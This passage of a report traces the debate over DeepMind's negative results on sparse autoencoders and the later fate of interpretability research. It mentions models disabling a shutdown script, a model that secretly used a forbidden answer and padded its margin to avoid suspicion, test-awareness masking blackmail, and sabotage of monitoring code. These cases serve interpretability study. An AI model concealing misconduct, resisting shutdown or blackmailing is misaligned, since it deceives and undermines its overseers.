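Another LessWrong commenter argued that a linear probe was bound to outperform an SAE probe. If the data are clean and labelled, the linear probe will find the best straight-line rule for separating the two groups. An SAE probe works from an imperfect copy of the same activations, and because latents are "basically linear", it can only learn some of the rules that the linear probe could learn.

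This claim is roughly right but slightly overstated. An SAE sets a latent to zero when its signal is too weak, and no linear probe can reproduce that exactly. In principle, this cut-off could help the SAE probe by removing noise. The DeepMind team had been counting on a different advantage, better performance on unfamiliar data.

The commenter had a good reason to doubt this too. A model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. The commenter called the model's version "schmarmful intent" and supposed that it had a 0.98 correlation with the labeled version. An SAE that captured schmarmful intent perfectly would score worse than a linear probe fitted to the researchers' labels, even though the SAE had described the model correctly.

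The commenter suggested telling the two apart by predicting what the model will do instead of how a person would label the prompt. For example, researchers could use the activations from part of a prompt to predict whether the model will refuse the request. If SAEs find the concepts the model uses, they should do relatively well on this test. Failing it would count against them more than failing DeepMind's test.

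Nanda had allowed that harmful intent might not be a true concept, so he and the commenter partly agreed. They differed over what SAEs are for. Someone who wants to understand the model should care about schmarmful intent, but a company that wants to block harmful requests needs a detector that matches its own definition.

Peng, Movva and colleagues later defended SAEs while accepting the negative results. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, they granted that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know, but argued that SAEs are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. They argued that this distinction explains why some studies succeed and others fail. Nanda had made almost the same distinction in his reply to McGrath.

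### Had the team given up too soon?

The December essay was more provocative, partly because it advised other researchers. Google DeepMind argued that more interpretability researchers, in both companies and universities, should take up its pragmatic approach. This gave researchers who disagreed a reason to say so, even if they accepted the team's account of its own mistakes. Hendrycks, who had long been sceptical of the field, thanked Nanda for writing the essay and said that most people pivot quietly.

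Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, also thanked the team but criticized its reasoning. He was suspicious of choosing research by asking how it will lead to a good outcome. He argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would change the world. He said they might have achieved much less if they had pursued only plans that seemed likely to bring benefits within ten years.

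He then extended the complaint to a generation of AI safety researchers, who he thought had settled for small improvements. Much of the field seemed to him to be aiming to produce persuasive memos for politicians, and pragmatic interpretability felt like another step in that direction. "Man, everyone sure seems to have given up," he wrote. He thought an older group of researchers had at least known what progress towards understanding intelligence would feel like, and he worried that their successors would abandon that goal without ever having understood it.

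Rohin Shah, who had co-written the March post, objected that Ngo was assuming the point in dispute. Many people believe that a series of modest measures can greatly reduce the risk from AI and don't accept that everyone will die unless someone first understands intelligence from the ground up. Shah thought the vast majority of progress in the world comes from modest steps. He named several kinds of safety research that might prevent a catastrophe, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

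Under this pressure, Ngo separated two complaints he had run together. The first was that some people were no longer trying to make AI systems safer directly and were working mainly to influence politics. The second was that others were trying to make them safer, but as engineers rather than scientists. He wanted more science, meaning work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance whether a solution would work. He saw ambitious interpretability as science of this kind. He thought pragmatic interpretability was nominally engineering and might drift into politics. For example, a method that stops models from behaving differently when tested could help fix a model, or it could end up being used to produce evidence for lab leaders and politicians.

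Ngo apologised for some of his wording and edited his comment to say that pragmatic interpretability was much more principled than the other work he had criticised. But he kept his main objection. He regarded only two areas of AI safety as robustly good, mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what it means to be an intelligent agent). He was unsure whether most of the rest did any good, so he saw the pivot as taking a prominent team out of one of the few areas he trusted. Shah replied that engineering work might backfire, as almost anything might, but that on the whole he expected it to reduce the risk substantially.

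The two men disagreed mainly about how AI safety is likely to succeed, rather than about SAEs, and candour about a failed method could not settle that. Ngo accepted the team's account of what had happened but still thought less of its new direction.

### The case for staying ambitious

Leo Gao, of OpenAI's interpretability team, published an essay defending the ambitious approach. He emphasised its use in debugging, or finding the cause when a system misbehaves. A commenter asked him what the goal was. If it was for one person to fully understand an AI system, it was unattainable, because the system contains too much detail for anyone to hold in their head. Gao might reply that the person need only be able to answer any particular question, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the system makes it wrong, which again requires understanding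 all of it.

The goal could also be an answer that is much more reliable than pragmatic methods can give, though not certain. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this, but experience had shown that when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, and that some parts push the output away from the network's final answer. Both effects make it hard to say what any single part contributes. The commenter also wondered why an ambition reduced this far shouldn't be called pragmatic, but liked most of the research that Gao wanted to see and hoped that people would pursue it.

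Another reader was pleased that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, as long as both kept publishing. Gao replied that he was giving his personal opinion, not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team. Readers easily mistake a researcher's essay for company policy, which can help a lab, but they may also blame the company for an admission its managers had no part in.

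Criticism of the pragmatic approach continued in May 2026, when Yogesh argued in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on a personal blog, that it combines the disadvantages of its two alternatives. Researchers who look inside a model have to do a lot of extra work, so if the field judges them only by whether some measure of safety improves, they will often lose to people who skipped that work. They also can't pursue understanding for its own sake, because which projects survive depends on the measure. Yogesh wanted researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving the numbers.

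Yogesh's example was a method Anthropic had just published, in which a language model translates another model's activations into ordinary English. Anthropic's researchers had warned that nobody could tell which part of an activation had produced a given explanation, and that the translator might describe things that weren't there. Yogesh concluded that the method fails as an explanation and may also fail as a safety tool, since a monitor could report thoughts the model never had. The worry is reasonable, but Anthropic's researchers had disclosed the weakness themselves, and it applies to this one method rather than to pragmatic research in general.

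DeepMind had already offered a partial answer to the dilemma in its December essay, which was that the objective test can itself be a test of understanding, as in the auditing game. Yogesh's point about which projects survive is harder to dismiss. Nanda had said in his December talk that his team aimed to check on exploratory work after two weeks and try something else if it had produced nothing they could validate. In the essay, the team acknowledged that this might sacrifice breakthroughs for quick wins, and said its members disagreed about how much undirected research to do.

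### What the authors hoped to gain

The authors appear to have said very little in public about how the admission affected their reputations. When Wiblin interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, four months after the post, the programme still introduced him as one of the founding figures of mechanistic interpretability and presented his loss of faith in the field's most ambitious goal as a warning worth hearing. So at least one outlet with a wider audience treated his pessimism as a reason to listen to him, although it might well have invited him anyway.

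In the interview, Nanda explained why credibility mattered to him while discussing a different piece of research, in which some AI models had disabled a script meant to shut them down. This looked like self-preservation, but his team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. The resistance disappeared when the team made clear in its instructions that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. Nanda said he wanted DeepMind's safety researchers to tell decision makers when a demonstration wasn't really frightening, "so that when something is scary, we can tell them and they'll believe us".

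But his team had investigated Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. A sceptic would expect Google's employees to say that a Google model was harmless, so that finding can't earn them much trust by itself. The SAE post was more likely to earn trust, because in it the same team reported something it would have preferred not to be true.

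## Did critics and rivals use the admission to call the work wasted?

At least one prominent critic came close to calling the work wasted. On 15 May 2025, seven weeks after DeepMind's post, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They opened with DeepMind's decision and ended by asking for fewer resources for the whole field. Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, had criticised interpretability for years. But they blamed Anthropic's leaders more than DeepMind, and no rival lab seems to have used the result against DeepMind in an official statement.

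### The argument for scaling down

Hendrycks and Hiscott first argued from theory that an AI model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, in which many weak connections between parts produce behaviour that no part has on its own. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a thought neuron by neuron. By the same reasoning, researchers probably can't explain a model by working up from its neurons and circuits.

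They also doubted that a short explanation could capture a leading model. The model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, a billion times smaller. If so short a description were enough, they reasoned, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation also has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

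This is a good argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but a researcher may want the answer to only one question, and that answer can be short even if the model is enormous. In DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment, a single weighted sum of the model's activations ranked unfamiliar prompts almost perfectly, although nobody could explain the model as a whole.

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers came to accept part of the critics' premise. In a footnote to their December 2025 essay, they guessed that networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". They saw little progress on the tail. Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably agree with this description, but the team was content to ignore the tail or limit its effects, and to see how much it could do with the legible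 part. Whether that is good enough for safety depends on how many serious failures come from the tail, and neither side offered a measurement of this.

The second half of the article is a list of techniques that had raised hopes and then disappointed:

- Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, produced pictures of what a single neuron in an image classifier responds to. Many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things, and many of the pictures were hard to make sense of.
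- Saliency maps highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. In 2020, researchers found that the maps barely changed when they set some of the model's layers to random values.
- In 2021, researchers described a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning. On a different dataset, it responded most strongly to quite different sentences.
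- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one particular task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- SAEs came last, with DeepMind's disappointing results as the evidence.

Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent", although companies and institutes had spent millions of dollars on it. Two of their five examples came from DeepMind's own reports of mixed or poor results, so the lab did give its critics material by being candid. But DeepMind did not share their overall judgement, and Smith and colleagues had said that SAEs were still useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. The inclusion of saliency maps is also odd, because Hendrycks and Hiscott define mechanistic interpretability as the search for the neurons and circuits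 behind a model's behaviour, and a saliency map only marks parts of the input.

Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that researchers needn't give up the field altogether, but recommended that everyone "scale down the resources we put towards it" and plan on the assumption that it won't work. They thought the field's track record should decide how much attention it gets, and that this had so far depended too much on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. One of their headings, "High Investment, No Returns", is hard to read as anything but a claim that the work was wasted, though they never used that word.

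DeepMind's post gives only limited support for extending the criticism of SAEs to interpretability as a whole. Smith and colleagues had speculated that the field was somewhat overinvested in SAEs, which are one technique. Hendrycks and Hiscott also needed to show that the other approaches were no more promising. The DeepMind team evidently thought some were more promising, because it was moving its own researchers to other interpretability projects at the time.

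The DeepMind result also appears only in the article's opening and in a few lines of the paragraph on SAEs. Without it, the article would have lacked its most recent example but been otherwise unchanged. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 research agenda, long before DeepMind tested SAEs on harmful requests. The admission gave him a topical opening and evidence from a source nobody could accuse of prejudice against the field.

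### Two versions of the opening sentence

The version of the article in the AI Frontiers newsletter opens by saying that Google DeepMind is deprioritising mechanistic interpretability. The website version, which has the same date, opens by saying that DeepMind researchers are deprioritising SAEs, which is correct about both what the team gave up and who announced it.

The difference matters because the second sentence in both versions reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more interpretability research the following month. Newsletter readers would think that two leading companies had reached opposite conclusions about the field. The contrast is much weaker on the website, because a team can drop one technique while someone else promotes the whole field.

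Neither version has a correction notice, so it is unclear which wording came first or whether one was meant to correct the other. The discrepancy was probably a slip. Further down, both versions state that SAEs were what DeepMind had deprioritised, although they call SAEs a "field".

The newsletter's sentence became more accurate in December, when the DeepMind team acknowledged that its new approach was something broader than mechanistic interpretability. The team still planned to keep studying the insides of models.

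### The method Hendrycks preferred

Hendrycks and Hiscott still wanted researchers to look inside models. They recommended representation engineering (RepE), which Hendrycks had helped develop. RepE studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits. They credited it with making models more honest and more resistant to attack, and with removing dangerous knowledge from them.

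So Hendrycks had his own method to promote, and the two camps had already argued about credit on LessWrong. He had complained there that other researchers were presenting a result that the original representation engineering (RepE) paper already contained. Arthur Conmy thought the accusation of plagiarism was wrong but agreed that the researchers had at first been poor at giving credit. This doesn't make Hendrycks's scepticism insincere, since he had left interpretability out of his agenda in 2021, before RepE had a name.

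A better objection is that he and Hiscott judged the two methods by different standards. They criticized SAEs for doing worse than a simple baseline, but listed RepE's achievements without comparing it to any baseline.

They also missed what may have been their best argument, that DeepMind's own experiment favoured Hendrycks's approach, representation engineering. The baseline that beat SAEs was a linear probe, which looks for one pattern across all of a layer's activations. Anthropic's simple subtraction, which partly offset Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested, also worked on a pattern of this kind. Both methods are very close to representation engineering, but the article mentions only "a simple baseline". A reader who knew what the baseline was might conclude that money for research on model internals should go to different methods, not that the field should get less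 of it.

One reader of the AI Frontiers newsletter thought the article drew too sharp a contrast between SAEs and RepE. He accepted the history of failed techniques and reported that his own team had run into the same problem with a small Llama model trained on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Of 15 features that looked meaningful, 13 made almost no difference to the model's predictions when the team removed them. The team then grouped features that tended to be active together, and three of the five groups had between two and seven times the effect of the best single feature. He had used SAEs to find something like the broad patterns that Hendrycks recommended. This was only a comment, with no data attached, but he may be right that the two approaches are less opposed than the article implies.

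### "Most people pivot quietly"

Hendrycks returned to the subject in a December comment. He thanked Nanda for the strategy essay and said that most people pivot quietly, but he also called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and told the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture". He named Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who did more than anyone to start the field, and described him as a close friend of the community's inner circle.

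Hendrycks, who writes on these forums as Dan H (the account's profile links to his personal website), had made a similar complaint in an earlier comment. He wrote that the community had failed to accept something as true because the key individuals it was built around had ignored it, and he called this a problem with small intellectual groups.

In the December comment, Hendrycks thanks Nanda for admitting the problem but blames Olah and his admirers for creating it. His respect for Nanda's openness didn't soften his criticism of the research.

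Many forum readers, perhaps most, rejected the second part, so Hendrycks added a note saying he was surprised and asking which of his points they disagreed with. The replies were about hero worship. One person thought it was a fault of society in general and connected it with the theory that great men drive history. Another defended the forum's view that a few people have far more impact than everyone else, but conceded that its members overvalue theory and curiosity compared with trying simple baselines. Nobody in that exchange discussed whether the money or the years had been badly spent.

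Another forum commenter made much the same charge from the standpoint of explainable AI, an older academic field. This person wrote that the failure of these methods was unsurprising, and that researchers should have talked much more about why it took so long for anyone to point it out. The commenter suspected that people had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to separate Olah's work from earlier methods with known weaknesses, and that the new methods had then failed in the same ways.

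### A reader asks whether to stop

The article also prompted a LessWrong reader to ask whether researchers should now stop focusing on SAEs or whether SAEs were promising enough to continue with. The reader summarised the article as Hendrycks, "from xAI", criticising Anthropic's focus on SAEs.

The summary left out DeepMind and narrowed the argument from a whole field back to SAEs. Its reference to xAI made the article sound like one company attacking another. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had named Hendrycks as an adviser when it launched in 2023, but his main job was at the Center for AI Safety, and the article wasn't an xAI statement.

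The reader wasn't convinced by Hendrycks and saw no reason why SAEs and representation engineering couldn't both be useful. The reader cited Anthropic's demonstrations as evidence, such as "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations after researchers amplified one latent.

One commenter who replied was more critical of SAEs but still opposed giving them up. They weren't very interested in people applying SAEs to another model without a baseline, but they were very interested in unsupervised methods generally, including some newer ones that work on a model's weights.

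The commenter also pointed to a detail in an Anthropic experiment. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a group of latents for Texas becomes active and leads it to answer "Austin". Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas with China by multiplying the China latents by 8 and the Texas latents by −2. The commenter argued that multiplying the Texas latents by zero should have been enough if the latents had separated the two concepts cleanly. The negative number may have helped by pushing the model away from "Austin". Even so, the commenter thought the paper was great and praised its authors for not overclaiming.

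Another commenter left it to others to decide how to allocate resources and recommended a different method, which estimates how uncertain a model's predictions are. Nobody in the discussion said that SAE research should stop. The commenters were only a handful of people on a friendly forum, but they had all read the accusation or a summary of it, and it didn't persuade them.

### Replies from people who stayed

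Two defences of the field appeared later in 2025. Neither mentioned Hendrycks or DeepMind's result, but both dealt with his arguments.

In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho of the start-up Goodfire disputed the claim that complex systems resist explanation. He wrote that biologists have made remarkable progress with such systems by studying them at several levels, even though they have to rely on imperfect measurements. Researchers who study a neural network can read every number in it and repeat an experiment as often as their resources allow.

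Ho also cited discoveries of orderly structure inside models. Goodfire had found that it could work out a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Other researchers, including Subhash Kantamneni, had found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotating around it. Kantamneni also co-led the probing study that counted against SAEs, but the two findings are compatible, because a model can have a neat internal structure even if SAEs are not the best way to find it.

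Ho listed SAEs among the methods that should improve with more computing power and did not discuss the evidence against them. His company sells interpretability tools, so he has an obvious reason to be optimistic.

Ho also guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full-time. Wiblin, introducing his interview with Nanda, put the number working on it in the hundreds, which may include students and part-timers. If Ho is roughly right, the field is small by the standards of the AI industry, which makes it harder to argue that interpretability has deprived other safety research of talent. But it could still have attracted too many of the few people who work on safety.

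Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, gave the more searching defence. His *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), written for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic were organising that August, addressed the doubts he met most often. He agreed with Ho that a neural network ought to be easier to understand than a living thing, because people designed it and it is a closed, deterministic system. If current methods couldn't explain such systems, he saw that as a reason to look for better ones.

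Potts thought it was unfair to say that interpretability had produced no improvements. In 2013, for example, two researchers developed a way to see what an image classifier was responding to and used it to find a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for a different kind of model. He also counted informal studies of how networks learn and behave, even those that relied on intuition and trial and error.

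The verdict depends heavily on how broadly people define the field. Hendrycks and Hiscott counted saliency maps among its failures, and Potts counted almost any careful analysis of a network among its successes. Under a narrower definition, the field would have fewer failures and fewer successes.

On safety, though, Potts largely agreed with the sceptics. He was optimistic about the long run but thought that interpretability had "not really come close" to making AI safer so far. He discussed an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users absurdly. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knew, they did not need to find a circuit inside the model to do this.

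Ho had used the same episode to argue for interpretability. OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off before the release, and he thought better tools might have helped them find the cause. He may be right, but his argument was hypothetical, unlike Potts's account of what happened.

Potts wrote that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the day when such tests stopped working. He advised the field to do deeper theory, study problems that people care about, improve more models, and "diversify away from AI safety". Someone who believes that interpretability was worth funding as science can accept all of this, but it is less comfortable for a lab that justified the research as a way to make AI safe.

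Potts, a critic of SAEs, had helped to create AxBench, a test of ways to steer language models on which SAEs did worse than simple baselines. In August 2024, seven months before DeepMind's post, he had written publicly that the rush towards SAEs seemed premature because no record of successes justified it. This supports "foreseeable" better than Hendrycks's general scepticism does, because Potts doubted this particular method and said what evidence was missing. By his account, his group built AxBench in a few months on a very small budget, so a practical test needn't have been expensive.

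In 2026 he wrote that most negative evaluations of SAEs had had little influence, and that attitudes changed only when influential insiders began to criticise them. He thought the reaction then went too far, like learning that a jigsaw is good only for cutting curves and deciding that carpentry is useless. This is one person's impression, and he had reason to feel ignored. But if he is right, DeepMind's admission changed attitudes that outsiders' evidence could not, and it also set off some of the overreaction that makes labs nervous about admitting failure.

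He also estimated the cost of repeating one part of the work. DeepMind's researchers had reported that training the Gemma Scope SAEs took over a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. He calculated that this is about 175,000 hours on a single AI chip, which would cost between $210,000 and $350,000 at typical rental prices. The estimate leaves out salaries, data storage and the team's other experiments. The computing for Gemma Scope, DeepMind's best-known SAE release, was cheap for a company of Google's size, and the researchers' time probably cost more.

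### Rival labs

No rival lab is known to have officially presented DeepMind's result as evidence of poor judgement, although rivals may have made that case privately to recruits or funders.

Anthropic had an obvious opportunity to use the admission against DeepMind in April 2025, a month after DeepMind's post, when Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He predicted that researchers would probably be able to diagnose problems even in very advanced models within five to ten years. He said that Anthropic was "doubling down" and wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He mentioned Google DeepMind only to say that it and OpenAI had some interpretability efforts and to strongly encourage them to put more resources into the subject.

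Amodei didn't mention in his essay that DeepMind's researchers had just lowered their expectations of SAEs after a disappointing comparison with a simple baseline. He described the technique as the breakthrough that had let Anthropic find more than 30 million concepts in its Claude 3 Sonnet model, and added that even a small model might contain a billion. He admitted that there was still a gap between such discoveries and practical value. As evidence that Anthropic was closing it, he cited an experiment in which some teams had used interpretability tools to help find a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model.

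Anthropic had good reason not to call DeepMind's work on SAEs wasted, because the same criticism would apply to much of its own. Goodfire was in the same position. Hendrycks was free to make that criticism because he had never backed the method and was recommending a different one.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers will pay for an explanation of a model's decisions. He said competitors who didn't want that to happen should invest more in interpretability themselves.

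## What happened afterwards to the method, the team and the field?

Anthropic also invested in interpretability outside the company. In mid-April 2025, three weeks after DeepMind's post, it joined a $50 million funding round for Goodfire, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). This was the second of three rounds, each much larger than the one before.

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor |
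|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| April 2025 | Series A | $50 million | Menlo Ventures |
| February 2026 | Series B | $150 million | B Capital |

The April round is weak evidence of how investors took DeepMind's news, because investors usually agree terms weeks or months before a company announces a round. The February round is better evidence. By then, investors had had ten months to hear that SAEs had disappointed, and they still valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. Menlo, Lightspeed and several other earlier backers invested again, and the new investors included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as Venture Capital Access Online reported in *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026). Goodfire's chief scientist, McGrath, who had founded DeepMind's interpretability team according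 to Goodfire's seed round announcement, had questioned that team's decision about SAEs.

So the field's commercial reputation survived both DeepMind's post and the call by Hendrycks and Hiscott to cut its resources. But investors were spending heavily on AI companies of all kinds, and Goodfire might have raised even more if SAEs had done well. Venture capitalists were also not the people whose influence Hendrycks and Hiscott had complained about.

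Goodfire did change how it presented itself. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* listed SAEs among the advances the company's researchers had pioneered. Ten months later, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* didn't mention them, and instead reported that Goodfire had halved a language model's hallucinations and found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. This may reflect the lower standing of SAEs, although a company with results to show also has less need to advertise a technique.

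### DeepMind releases more SAEs

Despite its change of priorities, the DeepMind team later released a much larger set of SAEs than before. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release also included transcoders, which use a sparse dictionary to imitate a step of the model's computation instead of copying its activations. The paper is dated September, and the team released the tools in December, according to Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). Conmy, Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both this paper and the March post.

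McDougall and colleagues said they were responding to a "surge of recent work using SAEs" and had been encouraged by the quality of outsiders' research with the first Gemma Scope. If they were right about the surge, many researchers had either not heard DeepMind's warning or not taken it as a reason to stop. The Google DeepMind team repeated in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritised fundamental SAE research, but said it still hoped the tools would be useful to others.

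The new SAEs lack some of the flaws the team found in March. For example, the team trained the SAEs for chat models on conversations that included the model's replies. It also penalized latents that fire too often, an idea it had explored in the March post. Its last round of SAE engineering was therefore somewhat useful, even in a narrow sense.

The new release was expensive. McDougall and colleagues acknowledged that a good set of SAEs costs much more to train than linear probes or steering vectors. According to Endigest's automated summary of DeepMind's blog post, the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. DeepMind might well have paid for this even if it had never published the March results, since outside demand was the stated reason. But the spending makes it harder to argue that the admission left the company unwilling to fund the method.

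The company was more enthusiastic about SAEs than the team was. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma Scope*, compares them to microscopes that help researchers find the source of problems. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) makes the same comparison, and wrongly describes the tools as made for Gemini 3, Google's commercial model, rather than Gemma 3. The company could still get favourable coverage for a method after its own researchers had lowered their assessment of it.

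### The team's new work

The team also had access to Google's most important models. Nanda said in his December talk that the team had been reading transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 and had found "a lot of weird stuff in there". He thought interpretability researchers could be useful even when they didn't look inside a model, because they had experience investigating why models behave as they do and knew the many ways such investigations can go wrong.

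He gave the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw into the code used to monitor it. The model might be acting against its developers or might simply be confused, and he doubted that a company would respond properly without a rigorous case for one explanation or the other. A team with this job needs managers to trust its judgement. The March post may have helped build that trust, but Nanda attributed the change in the team's work to other causes, mainly more capable models.

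The team does not seem to have published anything about applications or hiring that would show whether its candour attracted recruits. Public information shows only that the team kept its leader, its access to models and enough computing power for a very large release.

### A "breakthrough technology"

MIT Technology Review (2026) included mechanistic interpretability in its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies, announced on 12 January 2026. According to the reading notes in Knowledge Atlas' *MIT Technology Review*, Will Douglas Heaven, who wrote the entry, listed the key players as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. He also acknowledged that some people think language models are too complex ever to understand fully, a doubt closer to Hendrycks's argument than to DeepMind's finding about SAEs.

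DeepMind evidently kept its place among the field's leaders after its retreat. MIT Technology Review's editors probably chose their *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) too early to consider the December strategy essay, since the print issue's cover has a production date of 2 December 2025, a day or two after the essay came out. But they had eight months to hear about the March results. Heaven's account starts with Anthropic's research, which had produced some of the field's most striking demonstrations, so the field would probably have made the list whatever DeepMind had published.

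### SAEs in Anthropic's safety tests

Anthropic continued to use SAEs to examine new models before release. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described SAE latents and other interpretability methods as "practical tools". It used them more extensively on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

In one case that Anthropic described in the Mythos card, an early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It saw the answer by accident when it ran too broad a search while fixing an unrelated problem. The model then submitted the answer without saying where it had found it, and widened the margin of error to avoid looking suspicious.

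SAE latents helped Anthropic's researchers judge the model's intent. No worrying latents were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests it didn't mean to find the answer. Once the answer appeared, latents associated with cheating became strongly active. Latents associated with avoiding suspicion were active when the model chose its margin of error.

The DeepMind team still recommended SAEs for this kind of exploratory work. The model had also written that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so an attentive reader could have caught the cover-up from the transcript alone. The evidence that the search was an accident is more valuable because it would be hard to get from the transcript. Anthropic didn't compare the SAE with a simpler method in this case.

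When the researchers already knew what they were looking for, they often used other tools. They checked Mythos for awareness of being tested with a program that describes activations in English and a simple probe based on the average difference between two sets of prompts. They again subtracted difference vectors to suppress this awareness. The methods that had outperformed SAEs weren't always reliable either. Anthropic called its probe "somewhat noisy" and found that its results agreed only weakly with the English descriptions.

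Anthropic also seems to have used SAEs to look for concepts that researchers can choose in advance, a job for which DeepMind's results would favour linear probes. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos card, the company ran an automated search of training transcripts for latents related to deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). One possible reason is that an SAE supplies many detectors at once, without a labelled dataset for each, which could be worth some loss of accuracy.

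The method therefore kept a good reputation with the people who test Anthropic's models. This is weak evidence about the effect of DeepMind's post, because Anthropic had its own SAE programme and could judge the tools for itself. It does weaken the claim that all the investment in SAEs was wasted.

### New competitors

SAEs also had newer rivals. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic published its work on natural language autoencoders, the method Yogesh criticised for putting activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the company explains that it trains two networks together. One describes the activations in English, and the other tries to rebuild them from that English alone. The pair scores better the closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals.

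As with SAEs, a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. But Anthropic found that the English explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved. They are also much easier to read than a list of active latents.

One of the lead authors was Subhash Kantamneni, who had co-led the probing study. In an article written by an AI model, the news site The Machine Herald (2026) lists him among Anthropic's researchers. Publishing negative results on SAEs evidently didn't stop him from working at the company that had promoted them most prominently. That is a good sign for individual authors' reputations, but he was an MIT researcher at the time of the study, so he wasn't reporting the failure of his employer's method.

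Another Anthropic technique, the Jacobian lens, takes a word such as "France" and finds the direction in a model's activations that, on average across many prompts, most increases its tendency to say that word. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment in which researchers used the technique to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that a scenario was fake. The scenario gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone, and the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to 7% when the suspicion was suppressed.

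These techniques would probably have taken attention from SAEs even if DeepMind had published nothing. One of them, a network that explains activations in English, needs language models good enough to write the explanations, so it became more practical as models improved.

### Research on SAEs continued

Academic researchers also kept working on SAEs. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored each SAE on how easily another model could interpret its latents and how well those latents worked for steering. Steering means adding a latent's direction to a model's activations to push the model towards a concept.

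The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, this means that for two SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one will also be better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Wang and colleagues then developed a new way to choose latents for steering, by measuring how much each one changed the model's prediction of the next word. This raised the steering score by 53% over the best existing criterion of a similar kind, but it also eliminated the correlation between interpretability and steering.

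The result supported SAEs as practical tools but weakened the assumption that an interpretable SAE will be useful. It also supports the DeepMind team's advice to test usefulness directly. But Wang and colleagues measured steering with AxBench, a test Potts had helped create, so they could have done the same study without DeepMind's post. The AxBench results had already prompted a paper claiming that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, and *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford's website, turned the dispute into a rap battle.

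In October 2026, researchers were still assessing the evidence on SAEs in a critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. It cites both the probing study and attempts to improve document search with SAEs, so sceptical and practical research continued side by side.

It is unclear whether the number of SAE papers rose or fell after March 2025. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched for publications that used the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. Its data date from 17 April 2025, three weeks after DeepMind's post, so they show that the field was growing before the post but not what happened afterwards. The search also covered the whole field rather than SAEs alone, and such searches miss the forum posts and company web pages where much of this research appears.

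### How the story reached general readers

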